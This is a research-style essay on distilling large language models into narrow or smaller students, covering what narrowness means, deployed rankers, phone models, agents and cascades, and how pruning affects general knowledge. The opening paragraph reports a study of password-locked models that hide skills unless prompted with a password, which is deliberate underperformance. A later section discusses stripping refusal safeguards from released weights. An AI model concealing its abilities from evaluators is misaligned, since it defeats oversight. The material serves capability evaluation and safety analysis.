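A failed attempt to bring out a skill is weaker evidence than a successful one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the abilities without the password. But they warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model is better at the hidden skill than the people writing them. How hard evaluators should try depends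 on who might misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects evaluators to match the capabilities of potential misusers and lists fine-tuning among the methods.

### How the senses are related

If retraining a student teaches it a skill no faster than it would teach a model that never had the skill, prompting should not elicit the skill either, because retraining would be faster if a prompt could already elicit it. If neither prompting nor probing reveals a skill, the student will also fail ordinary tests of it. Narrowness after retraining therefore implies narrow content, which implies narrow performance, provided the tests are thorough.

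Pruning a network down to one skill may not fully remove its other skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, pruned small networks as far as they could while still being able to recover one chosen skill. A little retraining often restored part of another skill that the pruning was meant to remove, though this varied with the network's random starting weights.

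A narrow interface implies none of the other three, since it constrains the service and not the weights. The other three don't imply a narrow interface either. For example, a student with knowledge only of headlines may still be able to generate any text about them. Each conclusion also applies to only one skill, so a student that passes every test for chemistry may still have extensive knowledge of computer security.

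### Three hard cases

If two classifiers give the same label to every headline, no test on headlines can tell them apart, even if one was trained from random weights and the other from a pretrained language model. Lee and colleagues built a similar pair by training two networks to match the outputs of a model that had never been trained on Korean. The network that had previously been trained on Korean relearned it much faster than the one that started from random weights.

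*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the randomly initialized classifier to learn less. To reach the lowest possible loss, a model must distinguish two situations only if they call for different predictions somewhere in its training data. The simplest model that reaches this minimum makes no other distinctions. A classifier trained on bare labels need not distinguish a headline about two chemical companies merging from one about two bakeries merging. If it trains on soft targets, the teacher's probabilities for the two headlines may differ slightly, and the student must learn the difference to match them. Training on the teacher's written reasoning would probably require many more such distinctions. The theorem describes an ideal model, which training may not find. It also doesn't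 imply that a pretrained student will discard distinctions it already makes, unless something else favors a simpler model.

If a developer replaces a general model's output layer with one that has 35 labels, the network's interface becomes very narrow because it can no longer write text, but nearly all of its weights may be unchanged. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, studied this difference between outputs and internal features in image classifiers. They trained a new output layer on the frozen features to test whether the features still distinguished the classes of earlier tasks. In pretrained networks, the features had hardly deteriorated, even where the network's own answers had. If a developer trains only the new layer of a public language model, anyone with the weights can put the original layer back and recover the general model exactly.

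A small model that is weak at everything might look narrow because it scores poorly on unrelated tests, but it also scores poorly on headlines, its intended task. A specialist should beat a general model of the same size on its own task and trail it elsewhere. A generally weak model can also still learn new tasks. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) tested a compressed model that had lost much of its factual knowledge and judged the sentiment of a sentence correctly only 61.9% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 89.8%, about 4 points below its teacher's score after the same fine-tuning.

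### Capabilities, traits and safeguards

Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier to understand and verify. But a student is safer than its teacher only if the properties it lost were the harmful ones. The relevant properties are hazardous capabilities, such as the ability to plan a cyberattack; traits, which are stable tendencies; and safeguards, which are trained behaviors that limit harm, such as refusals. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice similarly requires developers to examine a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. Propensities are close to traits, and affordances are what a model's surroundings, including the interface, allow it to do.

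Losing a hazardous capability or a harmful trait lowers the risk, but losing a safeguard can raise it, so counting the safety-relevant properties a student has lost doesn't show whether it is safer. Suppose a teacher could answer 80% of dangerous questions correctly but refuses 95% of them, so it gives a useful answer to 4%. Its student could answer only 30% but refuses just 10%, so it gives a useful answer to 27%. The student is much less capable, but it is almost seven times as helpful to someone with bad intentions. If attackers can download both models and strip out the refusals, the teacher becomes the more helpful one, because it answers 80% of the questions and the student answers 30%.

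*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that removing safeguards took little effort at every model size it tested. With safeguards in place, the models' effective dangerous capability stayed roughly constant as size increased, because refusals improved along with ability. Without safeguards it grew, so a missing safeguard matters more in a model with more dangerous capability. Evaluators need to remove refusals before testing for hazardous knowledge, or they may mistake a refusal for ignorance. When they test the refusals themselves, they should use requests that the student could otherwise fulfil, because a student that responds to every request with a headline label isn't refusing.

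For the same reason, a missing safeguard hardly matters when a model can only output a class label. The headline classifier cannot explain how to make a weapon, even if it would not have refused. Each answer carries at most log₂ 35, or about 5.1, bits of information. This protection lasts only while the model is restricted to outputting labels, and it does not extend to traits such as bias. A classifier could still favor one company by labeling its lawsuits as routine news. Some labels are also hazardous. A model that sorts molecules into "toxic" and "harmless" gives a poisoner useful information, even though each answer carries at most one bit.

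## Where distilled models are used, and which of them are narrow

Companies use distilled models in roughly four ways, and only the first usually produces a narrow model.

| Type | Typical use | Senses in which it is narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone classifier, extractor or ranker | Scoring search results | Interface and performance, occasionally all four |
| Small general model with an adapter for each task | Writing and summarizing tools on a phone | Interface only, one feature at a time |
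| Small general assistant or agent | Multi-step tasks on a personal computer | None |
| Cascade, in which a small model passes some cases to a general one | Video moderation | No more than the general model behind it |

### Search rankers and other classifiers

A search engine has to score many candidate results within milliseconds, and large language models are too slow for that. The system in *SAGE* (2026) handles more than 10,000 queries a second. Its developers already had an 8-billion-parameter judge model that graded search results. To make a faster student model, they pruned about 40% of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model and trained it on written rationales. In use, the student outputs its grade as a single token, without a rationale.

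The student's grades matched the judge's fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.767 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Its ranking of the top five results scored 0.968 out of 1 on NDCG, which measures how close an ordering is to the ideal one, here based on the judge's grades. NDCG can be high even for a mediocre ranker if most of the candidates are about equally good, so kappa is probably a better measure of what distillation lost.

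Many search teams use an even smaller student based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *From Reasoning LLMs to BERT* (2025) reports a macro F1 of 0.717 for a large teacher and 0.708 for a six-layer BERT student. *K-CARE* (2026) describes how the Chinese retailer JD.com had an 8-billion-parameter teacher label a large set of search data, then trained a BERT student that responds about ten times faster. On Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, a 0.1-billion-parameter student sorts posts into five grades of relevance and answers 95% of requests within about 20 milliseconds. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025) reports that the student slightly improved user experience and ranking in a live test on 5% of traffic.

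The gains in live tests tend to be small. In *Graph-GRPO* (2026), another distilled BERT at JD.com cut the share of queries with an irrelevant product in the top ten from 11.97% to 11.65%, a drop of about 32 queries in 10,000. That is about the size of the sampling error for one such percentage, although running the same queries through both systems reduces the noise. The test compared the student with the model already in production, so it doesn't show how much worse the student is than its teacher.

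These students have narrow interfaces because the surrounding software uses only the grade or score they output. Their weights may be less narrow, since BERT learned from general text before it was trained on search results, and some of what it learned might help it learn another language task. But a model with 0.1 billion parameters can store little knowledge of chemistry or computer security.

Some students have no general training. *DMA* (2025) distilled several teachers into a set of decision trees that ranks documents for a question-answering system in under 10 milliseconds. The trees use numerical features of the retrieved documents and nothing from a language model's internals. They are narrow in all four senses, since they contain nothing that would help them learn an unrelated skill.

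A model used for one job can still be quite general. Roblox, a gaming platform, uses small students from Alibaba's Qwen family to interpret what players type into its search box. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) found that the students cut median response time by a factor of 3.5 to 5.8 and produced better search results than the teacher, after further training with reinforcement learning. Some of the speedup may come from the hardware, because the teacher ran on a shared company service and the students ran on a dedicated processor. The students began as general language models, and training them to interpret game searches would not necessarily remove their other abilities.

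Conventional content moderation models learn a fixed set of rules, and the student in *MatchLM2Lite* (2026) only detects videos that copy existing ones. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) instead trained a 9-billion-parameter model to apply whatever written policy it receives. It matched or beat much larger models across seven areas of harm and runs on a single consumer graphics card. It outputs only a label, but its users decide what the label means, so a forum could use it to find threats or a government to find criticism of itself.

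### General models on phones

Apple's main on-device language model of 2025 has about 3 billion parameters. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes how Apple, unusually, built the model's teacher from the model itself. Apple first trained the small model on about 14 trillion tokens, then expanded it into a larger one with 64 "experts", alternative blocks of the network of which only a few process any given token. After training the larger model on another trillion tokens, Apple used it as the teacher and repeated the last 10% of the small model's training with a distillation loss. Distillation improved the small model, and expanding an existing model made the teacher 90% cheaper to train.

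Apple then compressed the student's weights from 16 bits each to 2, shrinking its 3 billion parameters from about 6 gigabytes to less than 1. The student's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 67.8% to 64.4%. A change to the network's design also cut the wait for the first token by about 37.5%.

Features such as summarization use adapters on top of this shared model. Apple found that better general training improved every feature, which suggests that broad training helped even with narrow tasks.

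Apple describes the model as specialized for tasks such as summarizing and extracting information, and says it wasn't designed as a chatbot for general world knowledge. But its performance isn't narrow, since before compression it scored slightly higher on MMLU than Qwen-2.5-3B, a general model of about the same size, which got 66.4%.

The interface to Apple's model depends on the feature. Apple lets outside developers use the model in their apps and force its output into a chosen format. One developer could restrict it to 35 headline labels while another used the same weights to write stories. Apple also supplies tools for training adapters that teach the model new skills, so a user's phone may already hold the base model for a quite different specialist.

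In June 2026, Apple announced a new generation of models, custom-built with Google. One of the two on-device models again has 3 billion parameters. The other has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, loading the relevant experts from the phone's storage for each request. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Amar Subramanya, an Apple vice president, as calling the models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", Google's family of general models. AppleInsider also reported that Apple used Gemini to help build them through distillation and training.

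The larger on-device model also outperforms some single-purpose systems at the tasks they were built for. Human evaluators rated its speech 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.87 for Apple's existing text-to-speech system. They preferred its dictation 44.7% of the time and the previous system's 17.6%. The general model used only a billion active parameters for these tasks, so its other abilities took up storage but added little computation, whereas Drexler had expected unneeded abilities to use substantial resources.

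Phones still contain many narrow models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) counted 320 model files on one device running iOS 26.1, including 27 for ranking search results on the phone, 22 for managing power and 6 for filtering text messages. The count doesn't show how Apple trained these models, so they can't be assumed to be distilled.

Other phone makers also use small general models. *On-Device Language Models* (2024) reports that Google trained Gemini Nano by distilling larger Gemini models. By 2026, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models with up to about 4 billion parameters.

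### Small assistants and agents

Some developers distil a large general model into a smaller general model and release it as an assistant or agent. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of dedicated memory. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes how Meta distilled the model from Muse Spark, one of the company's most capable models.

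Distillation began in pretraining. For each token of text, Meta saved only Muse Spark's 256 highest logits, out of a vocabulary of 202,048, which avoids most of the storage problem that Aslan and Erdoğmus ran into. The student learned only from these logits for the first 95% of pretraining. Discarding the other logits introduces a bias, so the student trained on the actual next token for the last 5%. Meta later fine-tuned the student on successful transcripts from Muse Spark, then used on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning. It removed transcripts that revealed the teacher's identity so the student wouldn't learn to call itself Muse Spark.

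Muse Glimmer supports about 140 languages. It scored 94.7% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, 83.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 76.0% on a test of fixing real software bugs. These scores are close to those of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model of similar size, which did better at operating a computer's desktop (75.6% against 65.9%) and worse on several tests of tool use. Meta's scorecard compares Muse Glimmer with similar models but not with its teacher, Muse Spark, so it doesn't show how much of the teacher's ability Muse Glimmer kept.

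Meta argues that many public models for personal computers lack the specialization that agents need. It calls Muse Glimmer "purpose-built" for agents, but by this it means skills such as planning, using tools and recovering from failures, which help with almost any job. A model with these skills can do more on its own than an ordinary chatbot. Muse Glimmer isn't narrow in any of the four senses, and its license lets anyone fine-tune it for something else.

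*DuoMem* (Hosseini, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026), from Samsung, compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 4-billion-parameter student on agent tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The researchers trained an adapter for the student on the teacher's successful attempts and added teacher-written notes on similar chores to the student's prompt. The student's success rate rose from 4.3% to 77.9%, and it took 4.9 seconds per task, compared with 16.7 to 20.6 for the teacher.

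The teacher's reported success rate of 87.1% was measured without notes. With its own notes it reached 91.4%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the student's. Much of the student's improvement came from having notes at all, since notes it wrote itself raised its success rate to 55.0%. The adapter adds only 5.9 million parameters, so the student is still a general model underneath.

### Cascades

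In a cascade, a cheap model processes every case and passes some to a more expensive one. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a cascade for moderating videos at industrial scale. A router screens the videos and sends only the high-risk ones to a large language model that can also process images, because running that model on every video would cost too much.

If the first model costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a fraction p, the average cost is

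c₁ + p · c₂

Suppose screening a video costs 1 unit, a full review costs 100, and the router sends 3% of videos for full review. The average cost is then 4 units per video instead of 100.

How often the general model runs affects the saving but not the breadth of the service. For example, a shop's chatbot might use a small student to answer questions about deliveries and send anything unfamiliar to a general assistant. A request for help with a cyberattack will probably reach the general assistant, because it looks nothing like a delivery question. Even if the student handles 99% of traffic, the service can do anything the general assistant can do and does not refuse, so testing the student alone would not show what the service can do.

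The operator can avoid the problem by restricting the output of both models. In video moderation, the large model decides whether a video breaks the rules, so a service that exposes only that decision has a narrow interface, although the weights behind it are still general. Many cascades send a case to the large model when the student's confidence falls below a threshold, so they also depend on the student recognizing when it might be wrong.

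### Small specialists inside agent systems

Agents often call a language model many times to complete one job, and developers could send some of those calls to small specialist models. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these calls are repetitive and limited in scope. One call might extract a date from an email, and another might choose which tool to use. Developers already write long prompts to restrict a general model to a small part of its abilities, so a small model fine-tuned for that part should be enough.

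"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model to use a single output format reliably is also inexpensive, which matters when other software has to read the output. For training data, developers can record an AI agent's calls to its language model, remove private information, and group the calls into recurring tasks. They then fine-tune a small model on each group, sometimes using distillation. The paper suggests that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are generally enough.

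Belcak and colleagues estimate that small specialists could handle 40% to 70% of the language-model queries in three open-source agents, as Dubach reports in *NVIDIA Likes Small Language Models*. They would still use a large model where an agent needs open conversation or general reasoning. NVIDIA, which sells products for building such systems, likewise expects large models to remain in use where their general abilities are indispensable.

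Belcak and colleagues answer several objections, including that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, and so do better on any task. They reply that fine-tuning can make a small model reliable enough, and that agents break hard problems into steps too simple for the difference to matter. This reply is more convincing for extracting dates than for deciding how to break up the problem.

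Another objection is that a large shared model may be cheaper. A provider serving thousands of customers can keep its processors busy, while a company's own specialized model may sit idle for much of the day. Belcak and colleagues accept this as a valid view and say that which option is cheaper depends on the case. They invited criticism, and NVIDIA set up a page to publish the correspondence.

A more practical difficulty is getting a small model to behave correctly. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, studied an agent that helps home-care agencies fill shifts by deciding whether to offer each caregiver the shift. Five small models failed at this without fine-tuning. The desired behavior also kept changing during development. An early version approved only 2 of 49 caregivers, and changing one line of the prompt raised this to 40. Retraining a small model for every such change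 would have taken days or weeks.

Wang therefore recommends developing the behavior by prompting a larger model, and distilling only once the behavior has stopped changing. Wang's teacher model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and the student was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an adapter trained on about 11,600 recorded decisions. The student matched 91.3% of the teacher's recorded decisions on new cases. Its median response time was 2.9 seconds, compared with 7.1 for the teacher. Wang estimated its cost at $0.19 to $0.38 per thousand decisions, compared with $1.90 to $7.70 for the teacher. The student's cost estimate assumes a processor that is always busy, which the objection about shared models gives reason to doubt.

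Wang's student matched the teacher's recorded decisions 91.3% of the time, but when Wang ran the teacher again on 150 of its own prompts, it repeated its earlier decision only 72.7% of the time. These figures are somewhat hard to reconcile, although they seem to show that the student is more consistent than its teacher. If the teacher's errors were random and its behavior had not changed, 72.7% self-agreement would mean that it gave its more common answer at most about 84% of the time on average, so no student could reach 91.3%. Wang had removed recorded rejections that lacked a proper reason, which may explain part of the discrepancy, and the repeated calls may have differed from the original ones.

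A professional scheduler reviewed 77 cases in which the student and teacher disagreed, without knowing which model had made which decision, and sided with the student in 48. Overall, the student was right an estimated 88.8% of the time and the teacher 86.6%. But the student approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the teacher. Only one scheduler took part, and the student had not yet handled live traffic.

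Wang's student adds an adapter to an unchanged general model, so it is narrow only in its interface, which gives a yes-or-no decision with a reason. The breadth of a whole agent depends on what chooses its steps. Belcak and colleagues describe one design in which a language model chooses them and another in which ordinary code does. If a general model chooses the steps, the system stays general however many specialists it calls. Fixed code allows every model in the system to be a specialist, which is closer to Drexler's engineering system.

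### How common distillation is

These cases show that companies use distillation, but not how often. A November 2026 review by engineers at Meta, *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, offers some evidence but may not settle the question. Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues (2026) call their paper a "practitioner's survey" and name distillation, quantization and pruning as the most commonly used ways to compress a model. They say developers frequently combine distillation with the other two.

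However, the paper surveys published research, not practitioners, and doesn't count products or companies. "Most commonly used" is therefore its authors' judgment of the field, and can't show what share of deployed models are distilled or how many of those do only one task. The models they suggest for different devices, from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to a 13-billion-parameter Llama, are all general.

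Published deployments are also a biased sample. Companies are more likely to write about a student that worked than one they abandoned, and search teams at large Chinese internet companies seem to publish especially often. A proper estimate would need an inventory of models across many companies, like the one of Apple's 320 model files, with a record of how each model was trained.

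## How much general ability survives compression for one task

A general model that is trained and shrunk for one job may keep its other abilities, or it may lose them during the task training or the shrinking. Ghita and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in their June 2026 study of the headline classifier. They trained a full-size copy of the teacher on headlines. Separately, they pruned the original teacher and distilled the smaller models from it. They then tested all the resulting models on headlines and general knowledge.

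### How the study measured task skill and general knowledge

The general-knowledge scores come from two multiple-choice tests. MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected them from free sources such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) introduced a harder version with ten options and more questions that need reasoning. Guessing scores 10% to 12% on that version. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) notes that MMLU has become too easy for the best models, but it can still detect damage to a weaker one.

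For headlines, the main measure is macro F1. Each class gets an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the headlines given that label deserve it) and recall (how many of the headlines that deserve the label get it):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all 35 classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. If 90 of 100 headlines are about earnings and 10 are about lawsuits, a classifier that always answers "earnings" is 90% accurate. But its F1 is 0.947 for earnings and 0 for lawsuits, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

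The headline scores measure agreement with the teacher's labels, because nobody had labeled the 10,000 test headlines by hand. MMLU scores measure correctness, since the answer key doesn't depend on any model.

### Task training and shrinking

Training the full-size model on the task, without shrinking it, did little damage to its general ability. After training on 200,000 headlines, it scored about 82% on MMLU, compared with 83.61% for the teacher. Its MMLU-Pro score fell further, to between 57% and 59%, compared with the teacher's 65.54%. Ghita and colleagues conclude that general knowledge was not materially damaged, which seems fair for MMLU but too strong for MMLU-Pro. However, the teacher's scores are published figures for its base version, so part of the difference may come from the model version or the test setup.

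Pruning did far more damage. Halving the model's size lowered its MMLU score to 40.30% and its MMLU-Pro score to 17.17% before any distillation. The table below shows one series of students over five rounds of pruning and distilling, with each cut smaller than the last.

| Size relative to teacher | Headlines used in that round | Macro F1 | Accuracy on headlines | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
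| 73% | 25,000 | 0.774 | 87.9% | 71.96% | 49.05% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.768 | 88.0% | 51.42% | 24.97% |
| 31% | 100,000 | 0.754 | 87.8% | 37.33% | 13.58% |
| 16% | 200,000 | 0.770 | 88.1% | 25.54% | 9.16% |
| 5% | 400,000 | 0.643 | 86.4% | 24.95% | 5.92% |

As the students shrank from 73% to 16% of the teacher's size, macro F1 hardly changed, while MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. Four equal cuts to 16% gave a similar result, with a macro F1 of 0.776 and an MMLU score of 26.93%. These results support the first premise of the safety argument for this task, since sorting headlines seems to need little of what MMLU tests. But the smaller students also trained on more headlines, which may have hidden some of the harm shrinking did to their task performance. At 5%, accuracy was still high but macro F1 had dropped, which suggests the student was failing mainly on rare classes.

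The 16% student lost more general knowledge than its small size alone can explain. It has 5.2 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model from the same family, scored 72.7% on MMLU before its agent training in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*. The two papers may have run the test differently, but that could hardly account for a gap of more than 45 points. Pruning disrupted what the teacher had learned, and training only on headlines did not repair it.

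The pruning method also matters. In an appendix on what failed, Ghita and colleagues report that pruning mainly attention heads badly reduced the accuracy that distillation could recover, so they spread the cuts over layers and neurons. They also found that softening the teacher's probabilities with a temperature above 1, as Hinton and colleagues had done, drastically reduced the students' performance. Another pruning method might leave a different amount of general knowledge at the same size, so developers can't treat 16% as a threshold below which any student is narrow.

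The study covers one teacher, one set of synthetic headlines and a task with very short answers, and it cautions that tasks with longer answers may behave differently. Sorting headlines is also close to the best case for a narrow model. A student that translates novels or answers customers' questions would probably get worse at its task much sooner as its general knowledge declined.

### Why reasoning restores general knowledge

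The student's training data also affects how much general knowledge it has. Ghita and colleagues trained the half-size student in four ways, using up to 400,000 headlines.

| Training material | Weights trained | General knowledge | Headline task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | All layers | Falls further with more headlines | Peaks at 50,000 to 100,000 headlines, then collapses |
| Labels | Adapter only | Stays near the pruned level | Improves, then levels off |
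| Reasoning and labels | All layers | Recovers | Highest macro F1, and still improving |
| Reasoning and labels | Adapter only | Recovers, and ends highest | Improves quickly, then levels off |

Another pruning schedule gives a rough idea of the size of the recovery. It cut the teacher to 48% of its size in one step, then trained the student on reasoning for 25,000 headlines. That student scored 46.93% on MMLU, compared with 40.30% for the slightly larger, untrained half-size student.

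Bare labels don't have this effect because they take up only a few tokens. Training on them rewards the student only for choosing those tokens correctly, so its other abilities can decline without increasing the loss. When training can change every layer, training on more headlines can do more of this damage. An adapter doesn't change the pruned weights, which probably explains why general knowledge stayed near its earlier level.

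Reasoning text is hundreds of tokens long and uses more of the network. To reproduce it, the student has to write coherent English, use information about mergers and regulators, compare several categories and choose one. A multiple-choice exam requires much the same skills. Ghita and colleagues suggest that the reasoning text keeps the student closer to the teacher's broader behavior.

But reasoning about headlines could hardly have taught the student anatomy or constitutional law. The adapter students also recovered general knowledge, and they trained only on the teacher's text, without its probabilities. Soft targets therefore can't fully explain the recovery, although they might carry some such knowledge, as they did for the digit missing from Hinton's training data. It seems more likely that the pruned weights still held the knowledge and that training made it usable again. If so, the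 score of 40.30% understated what the half-size student knew.

The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the two kinds of adapter student differed in the size and placement of their adapters. Still, a developer who wants a narrow model at half size may have to accept lower accuracy, since the best headline classifier also recovered general knowledge. This tradeoff largely disappears at 16% size, where every method left MMLU scores near the guessing level. At that size, students trained on reasoning reached a macro F1 of 0.71 to 0.78, compared with 0.52 for an adapter trained on labels.

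### What a chance score can hide

A student that scores 25% on MMLU may have lost the knowledge, or it may retain it but be unable to answer in the expected format. Some scores in the NVIDIA study suggest a format problem because they are well below what guessing would produce. On MMLU-Pro, the 5% student scored 5.92%, and a 10% student from another schedule scored 2.27%, even though the 10% student still had a macro F1 of 0.745 on headlines.

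A common way of scoring MMLU-Pro could produce such results. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes software that searches a model's response for a letter in phrases such as "the answer is (B)". A response with no recognizable letter can't match the right answer, and a student trained on headlines might easily produce such responses. Ghita and colleagues do not describe how they scored MMLU-Pro, so this explanation is a guess.

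One student, at 36% of the teacher's size, appears to have had a formatting failure on the headline task itself. Its macro F1 was only 0.104, although the probabilities it gave to the correct labels were about as good as those of similar students. After another round of pruning and distillation, its macro F1 rose to 0.726. The paper suggests that pruning had disrupted the student's ability to write labels correctly, and leaves a proper investigation to future work.

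A test's format can affect a model's score even when no one has pruned the model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind. The 7-billion-parameter version beat chance on MMLU questions only when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers, which suggests that it knew some answers but could not match them to letters. In a separate test, the models had to pick the option containing a given word, which required no factual knowledge. Only the 70-billion-parameter version beat chance on that test.

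A model can also drop suddenly to chance on a test without losing all its abilities at once. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed layers from several models, then briefly trained them on general web text. MMLU scores stayed fairly steady at first, then fell abruptly to chance (25%) when about half the layers had been removed from Llama 2 models, or a fifth from Qwen models. The models' error in predicting web text rose slowly and smoothly through the same point. But predicting web text depends heavily on grammar and common phrases, so the smooth rise doesn't show that the models kept their factual knowledge.

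Other evidence suggests that heavy pruning does destroy some knowledge, at least in smaller models. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it questions in nine languages. The share it answered correctly at the first attempt fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share for which at least one of ten sampled answers was correct barely fell, from 57.0% to 56.3%. The model also kept most of its multiple-choice accuracy. In smaller Qwen3 models, however, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as accuracy on open questions, which Wen and colleagues interpret as loss of the knowledge itself.

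The 16% headline student is a small Qwen3 model that fails at multiple choice, so it looks more like the second group. The comparison is loose because Wen and colleagues included a passage in each prompt, which tested reading comprehension more than stored facts, and because they did no training after pruning.

Off-task scores can also overstate how much ability survives compression. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025), width pruning lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's MMLU score from 56.1% to 25.9% but raised its score on one version of a truthfulness test from 0.392 to 0.457. The paper suggests that the pruned model spread its probability more evenly over the answer options, which can raise that score without making the model better at recognizing the truth.

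The NVIDIA study therefore shows that the student with 16% of the teacher's parameters does well only on a narrow range of tasks, but not that its other knowledge is gone. Removing 84% of the parameters probably did erase a good deal of that knowledge, and Ghita and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training could not repair the damage from aggressive pruning. But they ran no relearning test. Before running one, researchers could check whether the answer format lowers the student's MMLU score by scoring it on the text of the answers instead of the letters.

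### General ability in models tuned for one domain

An influential early study, *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), found that small models lost a great deal of their general ability when trained for one task, solving arithmetic word problems step by step. The teacher was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, and the students were FlanT5 models, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. The teacher wrote 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems, and the researchers kept the roughly 130,000 that reached the right answer.

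The researchers trained the students on soft targets even though OpenAI's service revealed only the five most probable tokens at each step. Because the teacher and students split text into tokens differently, the researchers aligned the two sequences with an algorithm similar to those biologists use for DNA. They used the teacher's probabilities wherever one teacher token matched exactly one student token.

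They measured general ability with BigBench Hard, a collection of 26 difficult reasoning tasks.

| Student | Word problems | BigBench Hard, direct answers | BigBench Hard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million parameters | 3.0% → 13.4% | 24.2% → 3.1% | 25.9% → 0.1% |
| 3 billion | 13.5% → 22.4% | 39.9% → 3.2% | 35.8% → 0% |
| 11 billion | 16.1% → 27.1% | 47.4% → 19.6% | 41.8% → 0% |

Fu and colleagues explained this as a trade-off in which a small model's limited capacity forces it to give up general abilities to gain a special one. The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well, because BigBench Hard scores with reasoning had already fallen to zero at the first checkpoint, whereas arithmetic improved gradually over the rest of training. If arithmetic had been displacing the other abilities, they should have declined gradually too. A score of zero is also suspicious, because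 guessing would do much better on the BigBench Hard tasks that have only two possible answers. The students may have quickly learned to treat every question as an arithmetic problem.

Later results are also evidence against a fixed trade-off. The agent training in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* left general ability nearly intact. The puzzle training in *Failing to Falsify* did too, and an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from a 32-billion-parameter teacher even improved at mathematics. These newer models differ from FlanT5 in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference preserved their general ability.

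Task training can still make a student less like its teacher on other tasks. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) studied small models that draft text for a larger model to accept or reject. Distilling a draft model on translation led the larger model to accept more of the draft model's translations in every language tested, but often less of its story writing.

Developers of specialized models often regard lost general ability as a defect. Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, argue that specialized products still need to reason and follow instructions. They measured how much general ability two models had lost and then tried to restore it. The general scores below are averages over 13 tests.

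| Model | Measure | Before specialization | After | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, 4 billion parameters | General ability | 56.93 | 41.11 | 54.43 |
| | Role-play | 30.92 | 41.08 | 45.00 |
| Medical, 8 billion parameters | General ability | 59.48 | 49.97 | 55.88 |
| | Medicine | 56.48 | 60.96 | 60.95 |

The averages don't show the large differences between skills. The medical model's score on a revised version of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, rose slightly from 84.67% to 85.77%, while its score for following instructions fell from 84.66% to 48.98%.

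To restore general ability, Liu and colleagues used on-policy distillation with two teachers, each the same size as the student. A frozen copy of the specialized model graded the student's answers to prompts from its domain, and the original general model graded the rest. The researchers favored responses the student could learn more from, and filtered out corrections that the teacher's probabilities did not support. About 10,000 general prompts were enough to recover 84% of the lost general score in the role-play model and 62% in the medical one. Such rapid recovery suggests that much of the ability was still present, but the researchers did not compare the students with models that had never had it, as a proper relearning test requires.

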